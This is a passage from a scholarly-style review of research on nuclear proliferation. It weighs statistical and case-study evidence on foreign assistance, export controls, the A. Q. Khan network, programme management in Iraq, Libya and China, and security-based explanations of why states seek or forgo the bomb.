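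Bell's results weaken the case for capacity and the case for motive about equally. They do not show that industry or rivalry is irrelevant, and Bell did not think they did. A crude measure can miss a real cause. Threats, for example, affect policy only through what leaders believe about them, and an index of rivals' steel production and troop numbers doesn't measure those beliefs. A cause may also work indirectly, as when rivalry leads a country to seek an ally and the ally then persuades it not to build a bomb.

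Most models also assume that a factor has the same effect in 1950 as in 1990, which is doubtful. Jo and Gartzke observe that the five major powers built weapons almost as soon as they had the technology, whereas later states often held back even though they had the materials. Having the technology may have been almost enough to make great powers build weapons in the first twenty years, but had much less effect afterwards. A single average over the whole period would hide that change.

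Solingen and Malnight accept nearly all of Bell's criticism and add that experts already knew most of it. They object to his suggestion that case studies are less grounded in evidence and tend to pick cases by their outcome. They answer that careful comparison can test rival claims and is better at tracing how a decision came about. They also doubt that including every country is as much of a strength as Bell believes, because scholars disagree on which countries belong in the comparison and a very mixed group can make the measures less valid.

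Bell's 31 variables did not include the explanation Solingen and Malnight favour, which is whether a country's ruling coalition wants to open its economy to the world. Researchers often use the ratio of trade to national income as a proxy for this, but Solingen and Malnight point out that South Korea's President Park Chung-hee turned towards the world economy in 1964, when the country's trade was still very low. That is a fair objection to the proxy, and it casts some doubt on Singh and Way's result for economic integration. But it does not show that the coalition theory would have passed Bell's tests. Solingen developed the theory from the same short list of countries, and it has no more new cases to predict than the other explanations do.

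### Ten cases and many secrets

Whitlark and Mehta's *Hedging Our Bets* (2019) compares the ten states that have obtained nuclear weapons with the world's 195 countries. Observing each country every year produces thousands of rows of data, but these add far less information than the same number of independent cases would, because a country usually changes little from one year to the next. Sweden in 1956, for example, had the same neighbours and mostly the same ministers as in 1955.

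The shortage of cases is worst when researchers ask which programmes succeed. Jo and Gartzke's list has nine states that had weapons by 2002 and twelve that had tried without getting them. Suppose that six of the nine had a hostile neighbour with a large army, and that four of the twelve did. The rates would be 67 and 33 percent. If a historian then showed that two of the six had no such neighbour, the first rate would drop to 44 percent and most of the gap would disappear.

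Historians revise such judgements, and even a careful codebook contains inconsistencies and debatable choices. Jo and Gartzke's codebook dates the start of Yugoslavia's first programme to 1948, while their text and summary table use 1953. They count no Indian programme between 1966 and 1971 because the prime minister had cancelled it, although scientists kept working on explosives without permission. For Israel they chose 1966, when the parts of a weapon were ready to assemble, whereas the historian Avner Cohen dates the first device to 1967 and deployment to 1969.

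Moving the date assigned to an event by a year or two can matter a great deal if a war, a new alliance or a rival's test falls in between, because the supposed cause may then appear in the data after its effect. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complained that researchers seldom reran their analyses with other plausible dates. They also noted that the usual variables left out prestige and bureaucratic power, which are hard to quantify. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, recoding a few events can change a study's substantive findings, and the treaty's own effect is even harder to isolate because governments choose whether to join.

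Errors in one study's codings can also carry over into later studies. When analysts at PNNL, the laboratory behind the 2005 figures, built a model to estimate how inclined a state was to proliferate, they checked it against Singh and Way's categories, which they treated as correct. They tested it on past years because too few states were at any stage of proliferation in the current year. A model that passes this test reproduces Singh and Way's judgements, including any mistaken ones. It is better to repeat the analysis with a rival set of codings, as the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* does by substituting Bleek's.

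Some recent work has returned to comparing cases. Farago's *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) compares several countries' decisions to seek or abandon weapons and concludes that the traditional security explanation still holds up against its rivals. Case studies draw on the same few countries as the statistical work and are limited by the same secrecy, but good records can show why a government stopped seeking weapons, which an end date in a dataset cannot. More countries may open their archives, though the number of nuclear states will hopefully stay small.

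## How much did foreign help and export controls matter?

No nuclear state built its bomb entirely by itself, but the indices that Meyer and later researchers built measure only what a country could do alone. The United States worked with Britain and Canada, and the Soviet Union used spies inside the Manhattan Project and captured German scientists. Some later programmes got much more direct help, such as a finished plant or a weapon design. If that help determined whether programmes succeeded, the bomb may have spread slowly because the few states able to help mostly refused.

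### Sensitive assistance

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, looked for every case between 1945 and 2000 in which one state gave another sensitive nuclear assistance. This meant help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He left out scientific exchanges, uranium mining, ordinary reactors, bombers and missiles. He required at least two sources for each transfer and found twelve recipients.

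| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help | Weapon by 2000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | Yes |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | Yes |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | Yes |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | No |
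| Brazil | 1979 | West Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Iran | 1984–1995 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | No |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | No |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | No (2006) |

Only three of the twelve had a weapon by 2000, and six other states had built one without this kind of help. The yes-or-no coding also puts very different amounts of help in the same category. France built Israel a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers watch French tests. Egypt counts as a recipient because France helped it with reprocessing, yet Kroenig also uses Egypt as an example of a country that made no progress because suppliers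 kept turning it away.

To estimate the effect of assistance, Kroenig ran a survival model on 156 countries, controlling for income, industry, rivals, alliances, type of government and trade. The model gives each factor a coefficient, and raising e (about 2.718) to the power of that coefficient gives the hazard ratio. The coefficient for sensitive assistance is 2.093:

hazard ratio = e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

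At any given moment, a country that had received help was about eight times as likely to acquire a weapon as a similar country that had not. Kroenig reports this ratio of 8.1 as an increase of 711 percent, since a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The underlying risk was low, though. Nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years is about 0.15 percent a year, and eight times that is about 1.2 percent. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the coefficient is 1.478, which gives a ratio of about 4.4.

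These estimates are very imprecise. Kroenig's reported standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28 around the ratio of 8.1. The result also depends on China, Israel and Pakistan. It remained statistically significant when Kroenig dropped any one of them, but not when he dropped any two.

Another problem is that suppliers do not choose whom to help at random. Recipients of nuclear help had an enduring rival in 76 percent of their country-years, compared with 27 percent for other countries. They passed Kroenig's threshold for industrial capacity in 75 percent of them, compared with 23 percent for other countries. Threatened industrial states were the most likely to build a bomb even without help. Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching recipients with non-recipients that were similar on these and other measures, and the estimated effect grew to more than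 1,200 percent.

But matching can only account for traits in the data, and no variable measures how badly a government wanted the bomb. A government that asks for a weapon design has usually already decided to build one. Restricting the analysis to countries with weapons programmes partly addresses this problem, but some of those governments were much more determined than others.

Kroenig concludes that scholars should focus less on which states want nuclear weapons and more on which can produce them, but his figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The coefficient for having a rival is 2.382, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of almost 11. That is larger than the ratio for assistance, but less certain. Having a nuclear-armed ally cut the risk by more than four-fifths, though that estimate also has a wide margin of error.

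The individual histories are stronger evidence than the model that foreign help mattered. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. Less than a decade later it had a weapon, and by the time American intelligence understood the scale of the project, the United States had few ways left to stop it. China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design in the 1980s, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. Soviet help to China is a weaker example because it ended in 1960, four years before the first Chinese test, and China had to finish the work without it.

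### Civilian reactors and training

Fuhrmann went further than Kroenig in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), arguing that ordinary civilian help also spreads nuclear weapons. He collected more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a security threat. He found this even for help that most people consider innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He also supported the statistics with short histories of India and Pakistan.

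India fits his argument well, since it made the plutonium for its 1974 device in a reactor from Canada and extracted it with the help of American technology. The general finding is less secure. Kroenig ran a similar check and found that countries that had ever had foreign help building a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. Selection is a problem here as well. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, also from 2009, found that governments give civilian nuclear help to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier has a reason to want a bomb even without a cooperation agreement.

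Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked only at power reactors. He found 28 countries that had one running or under construction at some point and did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009. The energy programme came before the weapons programme in only five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), and of these only Argentina already had a working power reactor when its weapons programme began.

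Countries with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51 percent a year, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. The difference rests on few cases, with about four starts in 780 country-years against eleven in 5,418. When Miller counted only working reactors, the order reversed, with 0.17 percent for countries that had one and 0.25 percent for those that did not. When he included reactors under construction again and controlled for income and industry, energy programmes raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

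Energy programmes also did not clearly help countries to finish a bomb. Four of the nine countries that pursued weapons with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. These rates depend heavily on how North Korea is classified. It is counted here as having no energy programme, although an international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there. Counting it as having one changes the rates to five of ten and two of seven.

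Miller accepts that a power reactor gives a country engineers and plutonium, but he thinks its political effects offset this. Foreign suppliers and inspectors visit, and intelligence agencies know where to look, so a parallel weapons programme is harder to hide. A country with nuclear power also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel for the most common type of reactor, and all but one of them belonged to the main suppliers' group. A government that wants secrecy may do better without an energy programme. In 1983 the CIA saw no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought any such programme would depend on a foreign reactor, but Iraq went on to acquire enrichment technology largely unnoticed.

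Fuhrmann and Miller partly measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors, including the one Canada supplied to India. His results are reassuring about power stations but have little bearing on research reactors supplied without inspections.

The date of a sale probably matters too. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) points out that most major suppliers responded to India's test by requiring their customers to join nonproliferation agreements. Offers of nuclear technology then helped persuade governments to sign the NPT. An average over 1950 to 2000 combines those later sales with the nearly unconditional ones of the 1950s.

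### How suppliers came to restrict sales

In the 1950s a country buying nuclear technology could choose among competing suppliers, and Gheorghe shows from archives in several countries that India used this competition very well. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later told the Americans about the benefits the Soviet Union could provide. They also let Britain learn of their talks with France, and Britain then supplied a better reactor design on better terms. India refused to put its imported plants under international safeguards.

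Gheorghe uses a formula to illustrate the buyer's advantage. If a buyer can choose among ten suppliers and sets four of them against each other at a time, the number of possible contests is

10! ÷ (4! × 6!) = 210

More suppliers give a government more choice of where to buy a nuclear plant. Each supplier knows that the buyer can go elsewhere, so it has a reason to ask fewer questions about what the plant is for.

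The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but each feared losing customers to the other. They began to cooperate as their relations improved. In 1970 the United States brought the main suppliers together in the Zangger Committee, and the Soviet Union soon joined. This informal group identified the exports most likely to help a country build nuclear weapons.

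India's test four years later showed that this was not enough, and in 1975 the two superpowers led the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its January 1976 guidelines discouraged members from selling enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and required strict inspections of any they did sell. France and West Germany joined only under pressure. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed Iraq's secret programme, members agreed to stop selling such plants and to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself.

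In Gheorghe's theory, states can get nuclear technology from abroad more easily when suppliers compete, and how much suppliers compete depends on relations among the great powers. Great powers that are bitter rivals cannot enforce common rules on suppliers. Enforcement is easier when the rivalry is mild, and easiest when a single power dominates. The theory fits the slowdown in the spread of nuclear weapons after 1974, but Gheorghe compares only three periods, and other things changed between them. The NPT came into force in 1970, and by then the five great powers, which were the most likely to build a bomb, had already done so.

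South Korea provides more direct evidence, because declassified documents show its suppliers withdrawing. In the early 1970s it wanted a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada, and American analysts thought it could have a weapon within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold to South Korea. South Korea began to back down in January 1976, the month the suppliers' guidelines appeared. Its scientists later experimented with enrichment but found they could not make enough material for a bomb. President Chun Doo-hwan had ended the effort by 1981.

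The supply cut-off clearly mattered, but much of the pressure came from separate deals made by the United States, South Korea's protector. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's common rules may have contributed less than Gheorghe suggests.

Her Romanian documents are rare evidence of a government holding back because it expected to fail. In March 1967 the prime minister told Soviet leaders that Romania had no plans for nuclear weapons because it was unable to build them. "If it could, it probably would," he added. He may have been bargaining with Moscow when he said this.

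Gheorghe expects the controls to weaken as several great powers compete again. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that superpower cooperation on nonproliferation has faltered in recent years. The number of nuclear states has not risen so far.

### The A. Q. Khan network

Some sellers stayed outside the suppliers' group. The best known was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. Pakistani industry could not make everything the design required, so the programme relied on a network of foreign suppliers. That network later supplied other countries.

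Between 1987 and 2002, Khan and his associates supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and a weapon design to Libya. Many analysts suspect that Iran and North Korea got the design too, but Kroenig found no firm evidence of it. Egyptian officials may have met members of the network, though no sale is known. Kroenig rejects Pakistani officials' claim that rogue individuals were to blame for the exports, because heads of state and army chiefs supported the transfers. Gheorghe reports that other experts also doubt the claim.

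Montgomery argues that this "nuclear Wal-Mart" slowed some of its customers down, contrary to the usual view that it sped up the spread of the bomb. Urenco had abandoned the centrifuge design before Khan stole it, and his copies were incomplete and inaccurate. They did not explain why the designers had chosen one material or dimension over another. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to follow Khan's plans and needed six years to complete a design, while countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average. Iran and Libya then bought the same difficult technology, some of it as used or broken parts, and had less of the industry needed to make it work. Iran recognized that its first centrifuge was poor but could not test a new design until 2009.

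Buying from Khan also exposed the buyers. His customers needed the same parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that he was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they tracked a consignment from the factory to a ship, the BBC China, which the authorities intercepted. Libya agreed to give up its programme, and the network's collapse revealed parts of the other customers' plans. Knowledge of the equipment later helped foreign governments sabotage Iranian enrichment, for example with the Stuxnet computer virus. North Korea chose a better design and learned to make the parts itself, but its first test used plutonium, so Khan's sales did not bring that test forward.

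Montgomery has good evidence that Khan's network exposed its customers. It is harder to show that the network slowed them, because nobody knows what they would have done without it. He notes that the countries that seek help are often the least able to use it. Libya would probably have struggled with any design, so its slow progress cannot simply be blamed on Khan's. Pakistan is a better example of a program being slowed, since its scientists dropped a simpler plan, but it did get the bomb.

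Gheorghe thinks Pakistani technology brought Iran to the threshold of a weapon. Kroenig, relying on a 2007 American intelligence estimate, wrote that Iran might be able to produce weapons as early as 2009. Iran still had none in January 2026, so the help was less decisive than he expected.

### Can states now do without help?

Khan's customers may have paid for something they could have developed themselves. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with declassified American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had done this with very modest technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries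 could arguably match today. National industries have grown since the 1960s, while the technology has stayed the same.

In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2014), an interview about the study, Kemp said that the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. If so, export controls stopped being a firm limit at about the time the suppliers were tightening them. They can still catch a government that buys equipment abroad, as Khan's customers did. But a government that makes its own centrifuges buys much less abroad, and Miller notes that most of the countries that developed them by themselves did so undetected.

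Scholars who think the barrier remains often point to tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Engineers who have only a blueprint may not know which small departures from it will ruin the machine. Tacit knowledge helps explain why Israel and Pakistan gained so much from foreign specialists who worked alongside their own, while Libya gained so little from crates of parts.

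This objection is weaker against Kemp, because engineers can also acquire this skill by building a simple machine themselves. The two-year average that Montgomery cites is Kemp's estimate, and it suggests that many teams learned fairly quickly. Kemp accepts that a state must know how to run a research programme, and he thinks Libya and possibly Iraq did not.

A country with a centrifuge design still has a lot of work to do before it has a stock of weapons material. The successful centrifuge programmes in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's figures took 14 years on average. Some of those countries may have chosen harder designs, but much of the gap between two years and 14 probably comes from turning a successful prototype into a reliable plant. Export controls that no longer block a programme may still slow that work and make it more expensive.

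Kemp wants governments to focus more on why states seek the bomb. His best evidence is the long list of countries that could have built one and did not. If his dates are right, for about forty years many governments have been able to build a centrifuge plant in secret, yet only North Korea has joined the nuclear states since 1990. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and stopped there. Kemp thinks that most such countries were satisfied with knowing they could build a weapon if they needed one, and that those facing no serious threat valued good relations with the United States and its partners more than a bomb.

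## Why did well-funded nuclear programmes fail?

Kemp argues that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge, yet the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes failed. Both had plenty of money and international help, as Asmussen notes in *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, a Norwegian review of the main history of the two programmes. Jacques Hymans thinks that they, like most programmes since 1970, failed mainly because their leaders managed them badly.

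### Seventeen projects

Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), lists 17 dedicated weapons projects, meaning those in which the top leadership had clearly decided to build a bomb. Seven began before 1970, and all seven succeeded. They took about seven years on average, from three in the United States to, by his dating, 15 in Israel. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, three succeeded, after about 17 years on average.

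| State | Project began | Outcome | Years to first weapon or to the end of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Gave up | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Gave up | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Weapon | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Weapon | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Gave up | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Gave up | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Weapon | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Gave up | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided in 2011 | 26 by 2011 |
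| Syria | 2001 | Gave up | 6 |

If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, later projects should have gone faster than the American, Soviet and British ones, which began when nuclear energy was an entirely new field. Later states knew much more, and most had run a research reactor for years before they started.

The states that failed were also richer per head, on average, than those that built a bomb. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2013) reports that average income per head at the start of each project was $5,520 in the states that failed and $3,773 in those that succeeded, in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries. This is evidence against the view that poor countries failed because they were poor. It is weaker evidence against Horowitz's theory, which concerns the total amount a state can spend. China was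 poor, but its huge population gave it more to spend in total than Libya, which had a high income per head but very few people.

The list is open to dispute. Hymans adapted it from Singh and Way. He dropped Argentina because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project, and he counted Yugoslavia as a full project because President Tito had ordered a bomb in 1974. He admits that all such lists are unreliable but says that the other lists show the same trend.

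The perfect early record probably leaves out some failures. Jo and Gartzke's list includes Sweden's early programme, and a draft of *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) reports that Singh and Way's updated data list Egypt as pursuing a bomb from 1965 to 1974. Counting both as failures lowers the early record to seven successes out of nine, still far better than the later three out of ten. The increase in the time needed is less certain, because the later average is based on only three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years.

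### Why management might matter so much

A nuclear weapons project needs many highly trained people to work carefully on unfamiliar problems for years. Political leaders cannot check most of this work, and they cannot solve technical problems by intimidating staff. In Hymans's account, good managers give scientists and engineers ample resources, let them control how they work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Managers who rely on greed and fear get staff who avoid responsibility and blame each other.

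Hymans argues that a programme's management style depends on the type of state running it, which he describes using terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and a professional civil service protect technical decisions from politics. In a "neopatrimonial" state, a strongman rules through personal patronage, and officials expect him to interfere. A strongman who badly wants the bomb will interfere more, so he can slow the project. Most states fall between these two types.

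The weaker half of Hymans's theory is the claim that good institutions lead to good management. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) contains three reviews of his book and his reply. One reviewer, Fuhrmann, objected that the Soviet Union had the second-fastest project in history under Stalin. Hymans says that Soviet physicists kept a surprising amount of autonomy even in a police state, but that supports his view of management more than his view of institutions. Fuhrmann also pointed out that the United States, which had the fastest project, scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. India scores about the same as Yugoslavia, although Hymans treats India as legal-rational because of the civil service it inherited from British rule. Hymans considers the index very crude and puts little weight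 on it.

### China under General Nie

Hymans studied China closely because it looked like a counterexample. In the 1950s it was poor and isolated, and Mao Zedong was hostile to professional bureaucracy. Yet China began its project in 1955 and exploded a nuclear device in 1964, three years ahead of its original target.

Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project. Nie valued expertise above political reliability, which was unusual in Mao's China, and shielded his scientists from interference. "As a manager, I am a servant," he liked to say. He also had some help from a faction around President Liu Shaoqi that wanted orderly administration, and the project did best when that faction was stronger than Mao's.

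Finishing three years early probably mattered a great deal. The project's original target date was 1967, a year after Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against his opponents and much of the educated elite that disrupted the country for a decade. China's nuclear submarine project was still unfinished when the campaign began, and it suffered badly.

The submarine comparison is good evidence for Hymans because it holds the country and leader constant. But Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues' roundtable, noted that China's submarine-launched missile still took nearly two decades to complete after Mao, so political interference cannot have been the only difficulty.

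Nie's case also makes the theory harder to test. If a neopatrimonial state succeeds, a historian can usually find a talented manager to explain it, and if it fails, a bad one. Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies and that exceptional people can overcome them. That is reasonable, but researchers then have to judge management by what managers did, not by whether the programme produced a bomb. The Yale reviewer made much the same complaint about Horowitz's concept of organizational capital.

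### Iraq's billion dollars

Iraq spent about a billion dollars on its project in the 1980s but had produced no highly enriched uranium of its own when the Gulf War began in 1991. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, blames Saddam Hussein's regime. Saddam had put the country's leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest for objecting to a colleague's imprisonment. He released Jafar to lead the weapons project after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. The attack had angered Iraq's scientists, and for a while they worked hard and made progress.

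Then Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), in a review of Hymans's book, says the worst of the disorder began in May 1987. That year Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first working machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. Kamel also set scientists against each other and made them repeat work that others had finished. He abruptly switched the programme to a different enrichment method and bought parts on the black market so openly that foreign governments began to notice.

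Kampani thinks some of Hymans's own evidence points to causes other than political interference. Saddam left the scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. Jafar kept his teams from sharing information and insisted on an unproven version of one enrichment technique when a proven version existed. Iraq was also short of skilled workers and had weak industry. The same regime produced ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons, which a general theory of bad government does not explain. Those weapons may have been easier to make, but in that case the difficulty of the task and the strength of a country's industry matter alongside management, and Horowitz and Hymans each have part of the answer.

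Nobody knows how close Iraq was to building a bomb. In 1997 the IAEA estimated that Iraq, if left undisturbed, might have had a bomb made with its own material in 1994 at the earliest. Hymans considers even this too generous. Iraq had made little enriched uranium in nine years, which is stronger evidence of trouble than its failure to build a bomb in that time, since China's project also took nine years.

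### Libya's empty laboratories

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reconstructed the Iraqi and Libyan programmes from documents and interviews with scientists and officials. She summarises her findings in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016). Saddam Hussein split the Iraqi state into competing parts so that nobody could challenge him. Muammar Gaddafi went further and dismantled Libya's institutions to create what he called a "stateless state".

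Libya struggled to keep its nuclear staff at work. Some stayed at home because they disliked the commute, and others took second jobs because their pay was poor. Laboratories stood empty while the programme was supposed to be expanding. In 1977, during a conflict between Egypt and Libya, the Egyptians working there in effect went on strike for better conditions. According to a report by the VCDNP (2017), a nonproliferation centre in Vienna, on a seminar that Braut-Hegghammer gave there, the Libyan authorities believed they were only five years from a bomb. When inspectors arrived after Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, much of the equipment from the Khan network was still in its packing crates.

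Braut-Hegghammer argues that both programmes suffered from too little supervision rather than from micromanagement. Iraqi scientists hid major failures and delays from Saddam, who suspected this but had no institution that could audit them.

So autonomy alone is not enough. In 1948 President Juan Perón of Argentina put an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, in charge of a secret project to achieve controlled fusion, and Richter built a large laboratory on an island in the Andes. Perón announced success in 1951, but Richter had misread his own experiment. Perón's mistake was to trust a man whose work he could not judge. Kampani concludes that leaders need institutions in which experts check one another, and that secrecy makes such checking difficult. A lack of such checking seems to explain Iraq's failure before 1987 better than interference from the top does. It also explains why Kamel's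 threats made things worse, since frightened people have more reason to hide their mistakes.

### Why badly run states kept trying

Dictators with weak institutions may also be unusually keen to get nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in the published version of *Making It Personal*, studied personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the whole government. Such a leader may want nuclear weapons to protect his regime from foreign intervention, and few people around him can stop him. A strong conventional army would also protect the regime, but generals are much more likely than scientists to stage a coup.

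In their 2012 draft, Way and Weeks found that personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 or 7 percent of the years they existed, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.7 or 2.1 percent for all other regimes. Slow programmes alone could produce such a gap, because a regime that fails for thirty years adds thirty years of pursuit. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the chance of starting a programme, and their basic model gave a hazard ratio of 2.49 for personalist regimes. These estimates are based on only 15 to 17 programme starts, and some versions are not statistically significant by the usual standard.

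If they are right, the success rate could fall even if the bomb became no harder to build, because the governments most eager to start a programme would often be the least able to finish it. But personal rule does not always come with weak administration. Way and Weeks classify Stalin's Soviet Union as personalist but not neopatrimonial, because one man dominated a state that still had a highly developed bureaucracy.

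### Pressure, priorities and Pakistan

Later programmes also faced more opposition from abroad. Hymans replies that inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, whereas projects began to slow and fail in the 1970s. This is a good answer about inspections, but it does not cover direct pressure or force. South Korea gave in to pressure from its suppliers and the United States. War stopped Iraq's programme, and in 2007 Israel bombed the reactor Syria was building. Fuhrmann suggests that Brazil had less need of a bomb as its region became safer.

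Only Libya and Yugoslavia remain as fairly clear cases of projects that collapsed from within, and Yugoslavia's main problem was a shortage of people. By the time Tito gave his order, many of the scientists and engineers the country had sent abroad for training had chosen careers in the West. Hymans can still point out that, of the states that gave up, only Iraq had made much progress before quitting. But several of them might have got further with more time.

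According to the VCDNP, Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq and Libya failed mainly because neither leader made the bomb his top priority. Both had wars to fight and rivals at home, and when oil revenue fell they had to choose what to pay for. Hymans thinks this confuses cause and effect, because leaders lose interest when a project goes badly. He also notes that France succeeded with lukewarm support. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France decided to pursue the bomb in December 1954, and France tested one in February 1960 even though several of his successors had tried to end the project.

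Hymans infers from Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 that he had given up on his scientists, since he did not wait for their bomb. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq's economic troubles mattered more in his decision to invade. Her finding that the scientists concealed their delays somewhat supports her view, because Saddam could not have been fully disappointed by failures he had not heard about.

Pakistan shows that a badly run programme can succeed. Montgomery describes damaging competition between its plutonium and enrichment programmes and almost no oversight of A. Q. Khan. Pakistan had a weapon after 18 years by Hymans's count, or 15 by Jo and Gartzke's. China's help must have made up for much of the disorder. Hymans claims only that neopatrimonial states usually take longer and fail more often, so Pakistan's success is consistent with his argument, but it shows the risk of relying on a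 hostile government's incompetence.

### Building a weapon and using one

Horowitz rates the organizational demands of nuclear weapons as low, but his rating covers only the armed forces that would use them. It therefore does not conflict with Hymans's argument, which is about the laboratories and plants that build them. Montgomery makes a similar distinction between adoption, which means putting a technology into production, and integration, which means changing existing systems to use it. The dictators in Way and Weeks's study may want the bomb partly because it needs little integration.

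Both ratings can therefore be right, but this leaves a problem for Horowitz's theory. It is supposed to explain who acquires an innovation, and every failed programme failed before it had a weapon to hand over to the armed forces. If organizational capital belongs only to the armed forces, the theory leaves out the organizations that failed. If it also includes the laboratories, nuclear weapons belong in the same category as aircraft carriers, because both are expensive and hard to organize. That would help to explain why cheaper technology did not speed up the spread of nuclear weapons, since easier-to-build centrifuges do not make governments better at managing a programme.

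Bad management also cannot explain why most rich, well-administered states do not have the bomb. It can explain why Libya failed, but postwar Japan and West Germany never tried to build one. Hymans accepts this. He thinks the most important reason there are so few nuclear states is that most leaders with the means to build a bomb shy away from deciding to do so.

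## Did security guarantees keep capable states from building the bomb?

The security explanation of proliferation holds that states seek nuclear weapons when they face a danger they cannot otherwise meet, and that each new bomb gives the owner's rivals a reason to want one too. A leader who could build the bomb may therefore decide not to, either because no enemy seems to justify it or because an ally can be trusted to deal with the enemy. Early versions of this explanation predicted far more nuclear states than there are. Iraq, Taiwan and South Korea all faced serious threats for decades, and West Germany spent the Cold War on the front line, yet none of them got the bomb.

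Many scholars responded by looking for motives other than security. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue that these scholars gave up on security explanations too early. A state's bomb also affects its enemies and allies, who can try to stop the state from building it. A theory based only on the state's own fears will therefore predict that more states build the bomb than actually do.

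### Willing to build, and able to finish

In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a government is willing to build a bomb if the extra security is worth more to it than the programme costs. The gain is large only if the state faces a grave threat from which no ally reliably protects it. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, described the same trade-off in 1974 when he said that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. He was probably bargaining for those arms, since Pakistan had started its nuclear programme two years earlier.

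A willing government may still fail, because a bomb takes years to build and its enemies can attack before it is ready. Such an attack is costly, so the threat of one is credible only if the attacker would lose less by fighting than by living with a nuclear-armed rival. The theory therefore has two conditions:

willing: security gained from the bomb > cost of the programme

able: adversaries' cost of a preventive war > adversaries' cost of facing a nuclear-armed rival

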